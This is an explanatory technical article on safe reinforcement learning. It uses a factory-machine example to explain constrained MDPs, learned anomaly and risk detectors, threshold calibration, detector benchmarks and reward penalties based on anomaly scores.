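# Safe reinforcement learning with learned risk and anomaly signals

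## Reinforcement learning, safety costs and anomaly detection

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in deployment. This requires some measure of harm, which nobody can write down in advance for many real systems. Engineers therefore often train a second model on records of the system to score how abnormal or risky each situation looks, and use the score to steer the agent away from high-scoring situations. The agent's safety then depends heavily on how closely the score matches real harm.

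### Learning by trial

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a set of probabilities, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

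Suppose a controller can run a factory machine in either of two modes. The state is the machine's temperature, and the action is the choice of mode for the next step. The ordinary mode earns a reward of 1 per step, while a hot mode works faster and earns 3.

The agent does not maximise the next reward on its own. It maximises the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

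$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward at step t, 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen under the policy π, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. A policy that always picks the ordinary mode then has a total of 100, and one that always picks the hot mode has 300. The sum matters because an action that gives a high reward now can lead to states with low rewards for a long time.

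Training typically starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm makes those that lead to higher total reward more likely. This is a safety problem because an agent that learns only by trial has to experience a failure, such as overheating, before it can learn to avoid it.

### Why one reward number rarely captures safety

The hot mode's reward of 3 does not account for the risk of overheating. The temperature in this mode averages 66 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and about 2.3% of steps exceed 70 °C, above which the real danger to the machine begins.

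The natural fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every dangerous step. The hot mode brings in 2 extra units per step and has a 2.3% chance of incurring the penalty, so the two modes break even at a penalty of about 87. The best policy always runs hot if the penalty is 80 and never does if it is 95. The plant's owner presumably wanted to decide how many dangerous steps to allow, but can't work that out from the break-even penalty.

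Designers of real reward functions get this wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars, nine of which gave enough detail for a simple test. The test compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher total reward.

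Knox and colleagues then calculated, for each reward function, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory.

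One argument for lenient penalties is that an agent penalised too heavily for collisions early in training, while it still drives badly, may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the driving improves, so that it reaches its true value by the end of training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a fixed penalty weight sets an exchange rate between performance and a requirement but does not set the level of compliance. In one of their examples, a network had to have at least half its parameters at zero, and finding a weight that met this modest target without overshooting took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They object to penalties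 only for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable, not for soft preferences.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The alternative is to keep harm in a separate account. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up of states, actions and rewards above, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), a number recording harm or danger at a step, and a budget d:

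$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The agent collects as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within the budget. A designer can add further costs, each with its own budget. What the budget means depends on how the cost is defined. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that if the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state it cannot leave, and 0 otherwise, the expected total is essentially the probability of failure.

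In the machine example, each step above 70 °C has a cost of 1, and the budget allows an average of one such step per 100, without discounting. Using the hot mode all the time would produce an average of 2.3 such steps per 100. The best policy within the budget therefore picks the hot mode with a probability of about 0.43 at each step. It earns about 186 per 100 steps, compared with 100 for the ordinary mode alone and 300 for the hot mode alone. No fixed penalty singles out this policy, because at the break-even value every mixture of the two modes scores the same. Training algorithms for constrained problems usually adjust the penalty weight during training, and the budget determines when they stop.

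An expected budget limits only the average cost, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can meet it and still take isolated unsafe actions. If the machine's readings are independent from step to step, about 8% of 100-step runs under the policy just described will contain three or more dangerous steps. Where even one violation is too many, as with the torque limit of a robot arm, the constraint has to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such constraints are much harder to learn, and that designers often enforce them with a separate mechanism that checks the policy's actions before they take effect.

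### Learning the cost from normal operation

All of this assumes that someone can supply c. For the machine, a thermometer is enough. For a car, a power grid or a robot in a kitchen, the true cost (the harm that actually occurs) often becomes visible only after the event. Training then has to use a learned cost, which a detector estimates. A detector is a learned model that scores each state, action or sequence and raises an alarm, or flag, when the score passes a threshold.

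Training a detector on labelled examples of safe and unsafe operation is difficult because unsafe examples are scarce. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, attributes the preference for other methods largely to this imbalance, since normal records so outnumber abnormal ones that a large enough labelled set is hard to obtain. Good safety practice makes the shortage worse. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) study off-road robots whose human supervisor takes over before the robot rolls or gets stuck, so the logs include the approach to the hazard but never the failure.

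Even a large number of recorded accidents would not be enough, because the next one may be of a new type. For this reason, *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) records a robot's camera images while a task goes well and treats any large deviation from them as an anomaly. Engineers sometimes leave out bad examples even when they have them. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) trains a detector of attacks on computer-controlled machinery using only the 1,130,950 normal records among the 1,553,440 labelled records in its training partition. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, including attacks that nobody has catalogued.

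Normal-operation data are records of a system running acceptably, with few or no failures, and their distribution is the detector's baseline. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) calls for experts to review such records for faults that went unnoticed because they caused no serious error. Any faults that remain become part of what the detector treats as normal. The robot detector also needed a smaller set of labelled images, some of them anomalous, to choose its threshold, so a detector trained only on normal data may still need examples of anomalies. The baseline can also become outdated when conditions change, which Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) single out as a key problem for future work in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*.

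### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

An anomaly score measures how much an observation differs from the baseline of a detector that has seen only normal operation. A risk score estimates the probability or amount of future harm. People often use anomaly scores in place of risk scores, which can lead to false alarms, where the detector flags an acceptable state, and missed hazards, where it does not flag a dangerous one.

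*Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (Ahmad and Purdy, 2016) plots temperature readings from a sensor inside a large industrial machine. According to the documentation for *Machine temperature data*, the record holds 22,695 readings taken at five-minute intervals, or about eleven weeks of data. It contains three known anomalies. The first is a planned shutdown, which is far outside the usual range but harmless. As Ahmad and Purdy write, an anomaly "does not necessarily imply a problem". The second is a subtle change in behaviour at temperatures within the usual range, which marked the onset of a fault. The third is the catastrophic failure that the fault caused. A detector that looked only at distance from the usual temperature would flag the shutdown, miss the onset of the fault and report the failure only after it had happened.

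The same confusion occurs in models that interpret images. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) collected 610 images and labelled each as safe, anomalous, hazardous or both. It defined a hazard as a source of physical harm under normal interaction, and an anomaly as something out of place. It then asked six vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, to judge hazard and anomaly separately. When the models reasoned step by step from the images, they identified 96% to 99% of the hazards, but 27% to 40% of the scenes they called hazardous were not. On a separate set of images, one model mistook ketchup on a person for blood. The labels came from a few non-experts, and the models were not the strongest available by late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the models' tendency to over-report hazards.

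Kang and Seo trained a network to predict when a human observer would judge it unsafe to continue, and compared it with other methods after tuning each to a target of ten false alarms per hour. The network caught 85 of 142 hazards. A score based on how far the camera's view was from normal driving caught 24, 20 of them at one site where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the path. At the other four sites, where the danger often came from slopes that looked drivable, that score caught 4 of 92 hazards and the network caught 45.

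Predicting risk may not always work best. Two older methods that also predict trouble, one forecasting the human takeover and the other forecasting failure, caught only 12 and 26. When Kang and Seo retrained their own network to predict the moment of takeover instead of the earlier moment of judgement, its result fell to 34. What the score learns to predict seems to matter at least as much as whether it is called risk. But the better target required annotators to go through the video of 163 hazardous approaches and mark by hand when each became unsafe.

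### Where the score enters

A designer can use either sort of score in the reward, in a constraint or in a shield. To use it in the reward, the designer multiplies the score by a penalty weight λ and subtracts the result. Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk (2024), in *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a detector trained only on safe sequences of states. To use it in a constraint, the designer substitutes the score for c in the formula above and sets a budget for it. Both methods shape the policy during training. A shield instead checks each action the policy proposes before the agent takes it, and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. For example, in Recovery RL, an earlier method that Kweider and colleagues compare with theirs, a backup policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of an action passes a threshold.

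The factory machine now has a detector that monitors its temperature. In normal running, the machine's temperature has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The detector flags any reading more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, that is, below about 56.1 °C or above about 63.9 °C.

| Mode | Mean temperature | Reward per step | Steps flagged | Steps above 70 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
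| Ordinary | 60 °C | 1 | 5% | about 3 in 10 million |
| Hot | 66 °C | 3 | 85% | 2.3% |

(These figures assume that temperatures in both modes follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.)

Most flags in this example do not mark dangerous readings. In the ordinary mode, practically every flag is a false alarm, and half of them occur because the machine is slightly cool. In the hot mode, only about one flag in 37 marks a reading above 70 °C. The detector catches every reading above 70 °C, since it flags anything above 63.9 °C, but it would miss a fault that did its damage at 61 °C. The flag rate is correctly higher in the hot mode, but it greatly understates the difference in danger. The hot mode produces 17 times as many flags as the ordinary mode and roughly 80,000 times as many dangerous steps.

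## Building a detector from records of normal operation

The factory machine's detector needs only a mean and a standard deviation because it monitors one number. A robot's state can contain hundreds of numbers that depend on one another, and no simple range describes which combinations are normal. Engineers therefore fit a model to data from normal operation and score each new observation by how badly it fits. Researchers often call badly fitting observations out-of-distribution. The methods differ in their inputs and in how they measure fit, but all need a threshold.

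### Scoring a single state

An autoencoder compresses an input x to a few numbers with an encoder f and rebuilds it with a decoder g. Training adjusts both to make the average reconstruction error on the normal records as small as possible. The anomaly score is the same error on a new input:

$$A(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

If a machine's temperature and power consumption always rise together, a network can rebuild both readings from one number. It will then rebuild the readings poorly for a hot machine that draws little power. However, a network with plenty of capacity may also accurately rebuild inputs unlike any in its training records. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) therefore warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* against treating the reconstruction error as a probability of abnormality.

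Density models estimate how probable an input is under the baseline. The simplest, kernel density estimation, places a small bump K of width h on each of n normal records and adds up the bumps. For an input with d dimensions,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\Big(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\Big), \qquad A(x) = -\log \hat p(x)$$

Training consists only of storing the records and choosing h. The method can describe normal data of any shape, but the number of records it needs grows very quickly with d. If h is too small, the detector flags normal states that fall between records, and if h is too large, it misses anomalies close to the records.

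A normalizing flow can handle more dimensions. It is a network T that transforms data reversibly into Gaussian noise, and standard training makes the normal records as probable as possible under

$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(T(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial T}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term measures how ordinary the resulting noise is, and the second measures how much T stretches the space around x. The score is again −log p(x). Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, point out that the stretching is hard to estimate when x has many dimensions, as with features extracted from camera images. They drop that term in their own robot-failure detector, FAIL-Detect. They train a network to predict the difference between random noise and an observation, add the predicted difference to the observation, and use the squared length of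 the result as the score. (If the noise is independent of the observation, the ideal one-step prediction leads to the average of the noise, which is zero. The score then measures how far the network misses zero, much like a reconstruction error.)

One-class methods skip the density and learn a boundary or a centre. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network φ to map all n normal records close to a fixed point c:

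$$\min_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2, \qquad A(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

The training objective usually also includes a small penalty on the network's weights. The typical failure is collapse, in which the network maps every input to c. The training result is then perfect, but the detector never raises a flag. Designers reduce this risk by fixing c in advance and removing parts of the network that make collapse easy, such as constant offsets.

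The Mahalanobis distance is older and needs no neural network. It measures how far x lies from the mean μ of the normal records, taking into account their covariance Σ, which describes how the variables vary together:

$$A(x) = (x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Suppose temperature and power consumption have a correlation of 0.9. A reading with both two standard deviations above average scores about 4. A reading with temperature two standard deviations above average and power consumption two below scores 80, although each value is equally unusual on its own. If the data are Gaussian, only 5% of normal readings score above about 6, so a detector with that cutoff would flag the second reading but not the first.

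The method assumes that normal data form a single ellipse-shaped cloud, and a few extreme records can inflate Σ until real anomalies look close to normal. Zhang, Sun and colleagues address both problems in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They take the activations in the policy network's second-to-last layer as input, fit a separate mean and covariance for each action, and score a state by its distance to the nearest cloud. Their robust version estimates each cloud from only the most tightly clustered subset of records. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues apply a similar distance in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) to the last layer of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

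Random network distillation uses two networks with the same inputs. The first, f_T, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts the second, f, to reproduce the first one's outputs on normal records, and the score is the remaining difference:

$$A(x) = \lVert f_T(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The outputs of f_T are arbitrary, but f should match them where it had training data and probably not elsewhere. The method fails if f generalises so well that it also matches f_T on unfamiliar inputs. Xu and colleagues note that methods of this kind can be sensitive to the design of the network.

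### Scoring a transition

A worn brake may leave every state of a car looking ordinary and change only what happens after the driver presses the pedal. A dynamics model can detect this because its input is a state and an action, and it predicts the next state. Training minimises the prediction error, or maximises the probability of the recorded next states, on normal runs. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a common standard of comparison, trains several networks and draws several predictions from each. Its score is the smallest error among them:

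$$A_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \rVert^2$$

Here m indexes the networks and k indexes the predictions. The score is high only if none of the predictions is close to the actual next state.

A large error can also mean that the step was hard to predict, for example because a robot's foot was just touching the ground. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, therefore train a second network to predict how large the error normally is in each situation. They average the errors over T steps and divide by the expected spread of that average:

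$$\tau = \frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{T}}$$

They tested this on emergency braking in a driving simulator. Raising the car's acceleration by 10% made the trained policy sometimes hit the obstacle, and the detector recognised the change with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The AUC was 0.93 for heavy rain at sunset, which made the vision system overestimate distances. But the test needed more than 50 samples to become statistically significant, which takes over five seconds at ten samples per second and is too slow for an emergency stop.

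Ensemble disagreement uses the same kind of model differently. The engineer trains M predictors on different random resamples of the normal data and measures how far their predictions lie from the average prediction:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat s_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The predictors tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. With the worn brake, they would agree on the wrong next state. Because the formula does not include the real next state, the score would stay low until the car reached unfamiliar states.

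### When a sequence is abnormal but its states are not

Suppose the factory machine's thermometer gets stuck at 60.3 °C. A detector that scores each reading separately will never flag the fault, because every reading is close to the average. But normal readings vary with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and twenty identical ones in a row would almost never occur.

Tests confirm that detectors that check one state at a time perform poorly when observations are late or out of order. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on simulated control tasks, including LunarLander, in which the policy lands a small spacecraft. In one fault, the recorded observations lagged by up to ten steps, so each one was a real state that arrived late. The Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder,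 which both check single states, had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing, while the prediction error of a simple dynamics model had an AUC of 0.69. In another fault, the values of some variables were in the wrong order, although each value came from the same run. The two single-state detectors had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.66, and the dynamics model had 0.90.

Detecting faults that develop over many steps requires a longer window of sensor readings. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER, a detector that computes 794 statistics per sensor for each window. It targets disturbances that persist from one moment to the next, which drones and other real robots are likely to meet, and its designers suggest pairing it with a one-step dynamics model. Computing so many statistics makes DEXTER slow. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues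 (2025) replaced them with two, the average of the window and the similarity of its last reading to the earlier ones. A thermometer stuck at one value, for example, would show unusually high similarity. The team reports about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of about five percentage points over strong earlier methods.

A sequence of decisions can also be abnormal when each decision looks normal by itself. For example, a taxi driver who takes a detour to raise the fare makes only legal turns on ordinary streets. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to imitate normal runs and uses it to estimate a value for each state and action. The detector then checks whether the agent chose the action with the highest value and whether the values of the states rise steadily towards the goal. This improved the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses,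 by about 14% on average over earlier methods. The paper's guarantee that values rise applies to tasks such as reaching a destination as fast as possible, where every step carries the same penalty. State values show no such trend when a machine runs indefinitely for a steady reward.

### From a score to a flag

The usual rule is to score normal records held out from training and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, so that about 5% of normal steps raise a flag. The records have to be held out because a model fits its training data better than new data. In the fifteen-detector test, this rule gave a false-alarm rate close to 5% for both the best and the worst detectors.

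A rate per step can be misleading, since a normal run of 1,000 steps would then contain about 50 false flags. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranks of held-out scores, can control the rate per run instead. With 99 normal runs and a target of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Keep the 99 runs out of training and score every step in them.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these 99 maxima from smallest to largest and use the 95th as the threshold.
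4. Flag a new run as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

If the new run took place under the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the hundred runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. For n runs and a target rate α, the rule is to take the maximum at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

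where the brackets mean rounding up. At a 5% target, the smallest usable number of runs is 19, and the threshold is then the highest score in any of them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly this set-up.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs an engineer might have collected, so the rate for one particular set can be higher. If the runs are independent, the true rate has about a 14% chance of exceeding 10% when the threshold comes from 19 runs, and about a 2.5% chance when it comes from 99. Omitting the small-sample correction also weakens the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a robot failure detector, uses the plain 95% quantile without this correction and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

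A constant threshold works poorly for a task with distinct phases, because normal scores are higher in some phases than in others. Xu and colleagues let the threshold change over time. They split their successful calibration runs into two groups and average the first group's scores at each time step. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from this average, and they use the 95% quantile of these deviations as a margin. The threshold at each time step is the average plus the margin, which they can also scale to be larger in phases where normal scores vary more.

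Conformal calibration works with any score and any distribution, but it limits only false alarms, not missed hazards, and the limit holds only while new normal runs resemble the calibration runs. A detector that scored each run at random would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but catch only 5% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing detection with its failure monitor, Sentinel, would require calibrating on both successful and failed runs.

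### Why most flags can be false

A detector that catches 95% of dangerous steps at a false-alarm rate of 5% sounds reliable. Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe steps, which is 4,995. The share of flags that mark real danger is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

About 98% of the flags are false, even though the detector misclassifies only a small share of steps. If training penalises a policy for every flag, nearly all the penalties fall on safe steps. To make half the flags correct while still catching 95% of dangerous steps, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

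One way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence before raising a flag. If false alarms were independent from step to step, requiring two in a row would reduce the rate from 5% to 0.25%. In practice the reduction is smaller, because an odd but harmless condition usually lasts for a while and causes several false alarms in a row. Requiring more evidence also delays detection. In the fifteen-detector test, averaging one detector's scores over 20 steps raised its AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium severity, but increased the average delay before the first flag from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

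### How well detectors perform on reinforcement-learning data

Zhang and colleagues tested the robust Mahalanobis distance on six Atari games. Half of the test states were normal, and the rest contained random noise, contained noise designed to mislead the policy, or came from a different game. On slightly noisy frames from the racing game Enduro, the ordinary distance classified 50.5% of states correctly and the robust version 86.7%. When frames from Asterix appeared in Breakout, the robust version increased accuracy from 50.4% to 90.6%. But when frames from Space Invaders appeared in Asterix, its accuracy was 46.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

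The detectors in these tests were fitted to clean data, so the robust version's advantage there cannot come from ignoring contaminated records. The threshold may explain part of it. Both versions used a theoretical threshold that gives 5% false alarms if the data are Gaussian. In five of the six Enduro tests, the robust version scored exactly 95.9%, which is what a detector would score if it caught every altered state and flagged about 8% of the normal ones. The ordinary version reached 99.4% in two of those tests, which is possible only if it flagged at most 1.2% of normal states. The robust version therefore probably flagged states more readily, and calibrating the thresholds on held-out data would have made the comparison fairer. The advantage was also less consistent when Zhang and colleagues refitted the detectors during training, while the policy was still changing. In some of those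 tests, neither version did better than a simpler distance that ignores correlations.

Müller and colleagues argue that the field's test scenarios in general are too simple and unrealistic, and that they amount to classic pattern recognition. This criticism fits the Atari tests that use frames from another game. Telling Breakout from Asterix is image classification, and it does not depend on the agent's actions or their consequences.

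The two benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues partly address this. Some of their faults, such as a sticking actuator, act while the policy is running, so the policy's responses affect what the detector receives. The larger benchmark covers six simulated tasks with ten separately trained policies each. The table gives averages over four kinds of fault at five levels of severity. The last column applies the measured false-alarm rates to a case where 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous.

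| Detector | AUC | False alarms when it catches 95% of abnormal steps | Steps to first flag, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Flags per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 61% | 47 | about 640 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 | about 410 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 33% | 31 | about 350 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 | about 360 |
| Single dynamics model | 0.911 | 24% | 12 | about 250 |
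| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 | about 230 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | about 140 |

Detectors that compare a predicted next state with the real one clearly outperform those that score a state alone. Even the best detector has a false-alarm rate of 13% when set to catch 95% of the abnormal steps, so the 5% false-alarm rate in the worked example was optimistic.

Mittag and colleagues designed ACTI, which compares the probability of a step under a forward model with its probability under a model that runs backwards in time. Their control experiment suggests that the backward model is unnecessary. They recommend a version with only the forward model, because its AUC did not differ significantly and it raised its first flag about two steps sooner. Much of ACTI's advantage seems to come from simpler choices, such as averaging over 20 steps and comparing each score with normal scores from the same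 point in a run.

That second choice also matters for evaluation. Many detectors' scores rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong, so a test that compares scores before and after a fault will count this rise as detection. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as abnormal, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect something. Their benchmarks therefore compare each score with one from a matching fault-free run at the same time step. In the earlier benchmark, which used only LunarLander, this reduced one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54. Older results without such a control may overstate how well detectors work.

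A detector with a good AUC can also be slow to flag a fault. In the LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM had the highest average AUC of eight detectors, but its first flag came an average of 272 steps into the 334 that remained after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and most abnormal scores were below it. In the later benchmark, which used a 95th-percentile threshold and a different mix of tasks and faults, the delay was about 13 steps.

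The figures in the table still come from favourable conditions. Everything is simulated, and three of the four faults alter recorded observations after the run ends, which makes them easier to detect than many changes in how the system behaves. When the dynamics of LunarLander changed gradually, no detector achieved an AUC above 0.73.

FAIL-Detect provides evidence from real robots, although their policies were trained by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failure that needed no examples of failure. In simulation, the robots did tasks such as placing a square nut on a peg, and in some runs the camera moved by 10 cm partway through. The two real tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The flow-based score did best most often, and random network distillation also did well in simulation. The scores often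 jumped at visible events, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper. FAIL-Detect therefore mostly recognises failures as they happen and gives little advance warning.

Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs it flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Guessing would give 50%. Both figures are for the best-performing score in each setting, which an engineer could not have identified beforehand without failure data. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

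The false-alarm guarantee did not hold reliably when conditions changed on the real robots. With a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula on the table, or a green towel in place of the usual white or grey one, most detectors sometimes flagged nearly every successful run when they used thresholds from ordinary runs. Xu and colleagues argue that many of these runs were slow and jerky, and that flagging them was perhaps justified. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone first has to collect those runs and judge them successful.

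## Subtracting the anomaly score from the reward

The simplest way to use a detector in training is to subtract its score from the reward. The training algorithm itself does not change, and the policy learns to avoid high anomaly scores in the same way that it learns to avoid low rewards. With a penalty weight λ and an anomaly score A, the agent receives

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda A_t$$

at each step. A designer can also apply the penalty only when the score exceeds a threshold θ, so that ordinary variation costs nothing, or can ignore the size of the score and charge a flat λ for every flag. In each case the designer has to fix λ before training starts.

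### The break-even weight

Suppose the factory machine's controller pays a flat λ per flag. The detector flags 5% of steps in the ordinary mode and 85% in the hot mode, so the average rewards per step are 1 − 0.05λ and 3 − 0.85λ. They are equal when

$$1 - 0.05\lambda = 3 - 0.85\lambda, \qquad \lambda = 2.5$$

Below 2.5 the best policy always runs hot, and above 2.5 it never does, just as with a fixed charge per dangerous step.

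The break-even value also depends on the form of the penalty. The table's score is the squared distance from the mean temperature, measured in standard deviations, which is what the Mahalanobis formula reduces to for a single variable.

| What the agent pays | Average charge, ordinary mode | Average charge, hot mode | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ for each flag | 0.05λ | 0.85λ | 2.5 |
| λ times the score, above the threshold only | 0.28λ | 9.7λ | 0.21 |
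| λ times the score, at every step | λ | 10λ | 0.22 |

With λ = 1, the policy would always run hot under the flat penalty and never under the other two. The threshold hardly changes the break-even value here, but it cuts the average penalty during ordinary operation by more than two thirds.

With only two modes, the anomaly penalty can produce the same choices as a penalty on real danger, because the dangerous mode is also the unusual one. This stops being true if the machine has a third, cool mode that runs at an average of 54 °C and earns 1.5 per step. The cool mode is safer than the ordinary mode and earns more. But 54 °C is as far below the usual average as the hot mode's 66 °C is above it, so the detector flags 85% of steps in both modes. The cool mode therefore receives the same penalty as the hot mode and earns 1.5 less per step, so no value of λ can make it the best choice. If the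 penalty instead applied to each step above 70 °C, any value greater than about 66 would make the cool mode the best choice.

### Scaling, clipping and timid policies

Different detectors give scores in different units, so a weight tuned for one detector may be useless for another. Dividing each detector's scores by their standard deviation on held-out normal data puts them on a common scale, but the right weight still depends on the size of the reward.

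Extreme scores cause a separate problem. Suppose someone switches the machine off and it cools to 20 °C, 20 standard deviations below the mean, so the squared score is 400. With the every-step penalty at its break-even weight, the penalty for one step with the machine off is about 89, equal to the net reward from about 114 ordinary steps. A policy trained this way would learn to avoid shutting down, even when a shutdown is the safest action.

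The usual way to protect training from extreme scores is to clip them, so that any score above a maximum counts as the maximum. With a maximum of 25, a step with the machine off would reduce the reward by about 5.6. However, 25 is also the score at 70 °C, where the danger begins. Every dangerous temperature would then carry the same penalty, and the agent would gain nothing by cooling an overheated machine from 120 °C to 80 °C.

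A large weight can make a policy too cautious, because it also increases the penalty for false alarms. At λ = 20 per flag, the penalties from the 5% false-alarm rate cancel out the reward of the ordinary mode, and at any higher weight normal operation has a negative average reward. In that case, if switching off ends the episode, the agent avoids all further penalties by switching off at once. If the episode continues with the machine off, the detector flags every step, so the agent does better to keep running.

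The effect is strongest early in training, when a new policy often reaches states unlike the baseline and is penalised almost everywhere. It may settle into a small set of familiar states before it discovers better ones that are also safe. For collision penalties, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight and raising it gradually, which should help here as well. Constrained training goes further and adjusts λ automatically. But neither method changes what the score measures, and a penalty on unusual states will always favour behaviour that resembles the baseline.

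### AnoSeqs: penalising unusual sequences

Kweider and colleagues tested a thresholded penalty in a method they call AnoSeqs. It uses two environments. The source environment is a simulator in which failures cost nothing, and the target environment stands for the real system, where they do. The method has five steps:

1. Train an agent in the source environment and record the states it visits.
2. Keep only the safe sequences, those without a collision, damage to the agent or an early end to the episode.
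3. Train a transformer autoencoder to rebuild these sequences. (A transformer is a network that relates every item in a sequence to the others.)
4. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on the safe sequences.
5. Train a new policy in the target environment, subtracting λ times the anomaly score whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the errors in a window of recent steps, and the weights rise steeply with the error. When errors are around 0.001, as in these experiments, nearly all the weight falls on the step with the largest error. The threshold is based on the mean error, so more than 5% of safe sequences probably score above it.

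The three target environments were simulations. In Ant Run, a four-legged robot earns reward for running down an avenue and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In Point Goal, a simple robot has to reach a target without touching hazards. In MetaDrive, a car has to reach landmarks quickly without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. The weight λ was 100 in the first two and 10 in MetaDrive.

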